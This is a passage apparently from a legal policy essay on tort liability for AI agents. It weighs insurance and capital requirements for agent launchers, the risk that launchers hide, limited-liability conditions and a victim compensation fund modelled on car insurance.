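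Requiring insurance for every agent would be premature while insurers are withdrawing cover, because it would ban any agent that no insurer would accept. A ban might be right for an agent nobody can stop, but not for one that buys office supplies under a $500 cap. A legislature could begin with agents that handle large amounts of other people's money, and could accept cash or staked collateral in place of a policy.

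### The objection that launchers will hide

The most serious practical objection is that a launcher told to set aside $1 million can seal the agent's key, stay anonymous and set aside nothing. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the judgment-proof defendant, who cannot pay, from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court. A rule against judgment-proof companies could turn more launchers into disappearing defendants. Delaware officials make a similar argument for offering AI agents a legal form that their owners will want to use.

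In the invented case, such a rule would leave victims as a group worse off only if more than about 83 percent of launchers hid. An LLC with $400,000 skips the precaution and leaves $1.6 million unpaid in an accident, which is an expected $80,000 a year. Raising its capital to $1 million, just enough to make the precaution worth buying, would cut the expected unpaid loss to $20,000 a year. If the launcher hid instead, that loss would rise to $92,500. The threshold is high because a thinly funded LLC already leaves victims almost as badly off as an anonymous agent does, so they lose little if some launchers hide and gain much from those that comply.

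Ordinary businesses that need banks, customers and courts also have little reason to hide. Some people who launch meme coins may not need these things, but they would probably have avoided registration anyway.

A legislature could reduce the temptation by granting limited liability only to owners who provide money to pay victims. Millon argues in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability* that owners of companies likely to injure others should lose limited liability if they provide neither reasonable insurance nor cash reserves. Under such a rule, a launcher could still register cheaply and keep little in the company, but would be personally liable for the agent's torts. The victim would at least have a company to sue and a better chance of finding its owner.

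Car insurance offers a model for compensating people harmed by launchers who hide anyway. Shavell describes public funds in New York and New Jersey that covered accident victims whose injurers could not pay. Car insurers contributed to New Jersey's fund. A similar fund for victims of AI agents could charge exchanges and the companies that host agents. It would not make anonymous launchers careful, but hosts might become more selective about which agents they accept if the hosts whose agents caused the most claims had to pay more.
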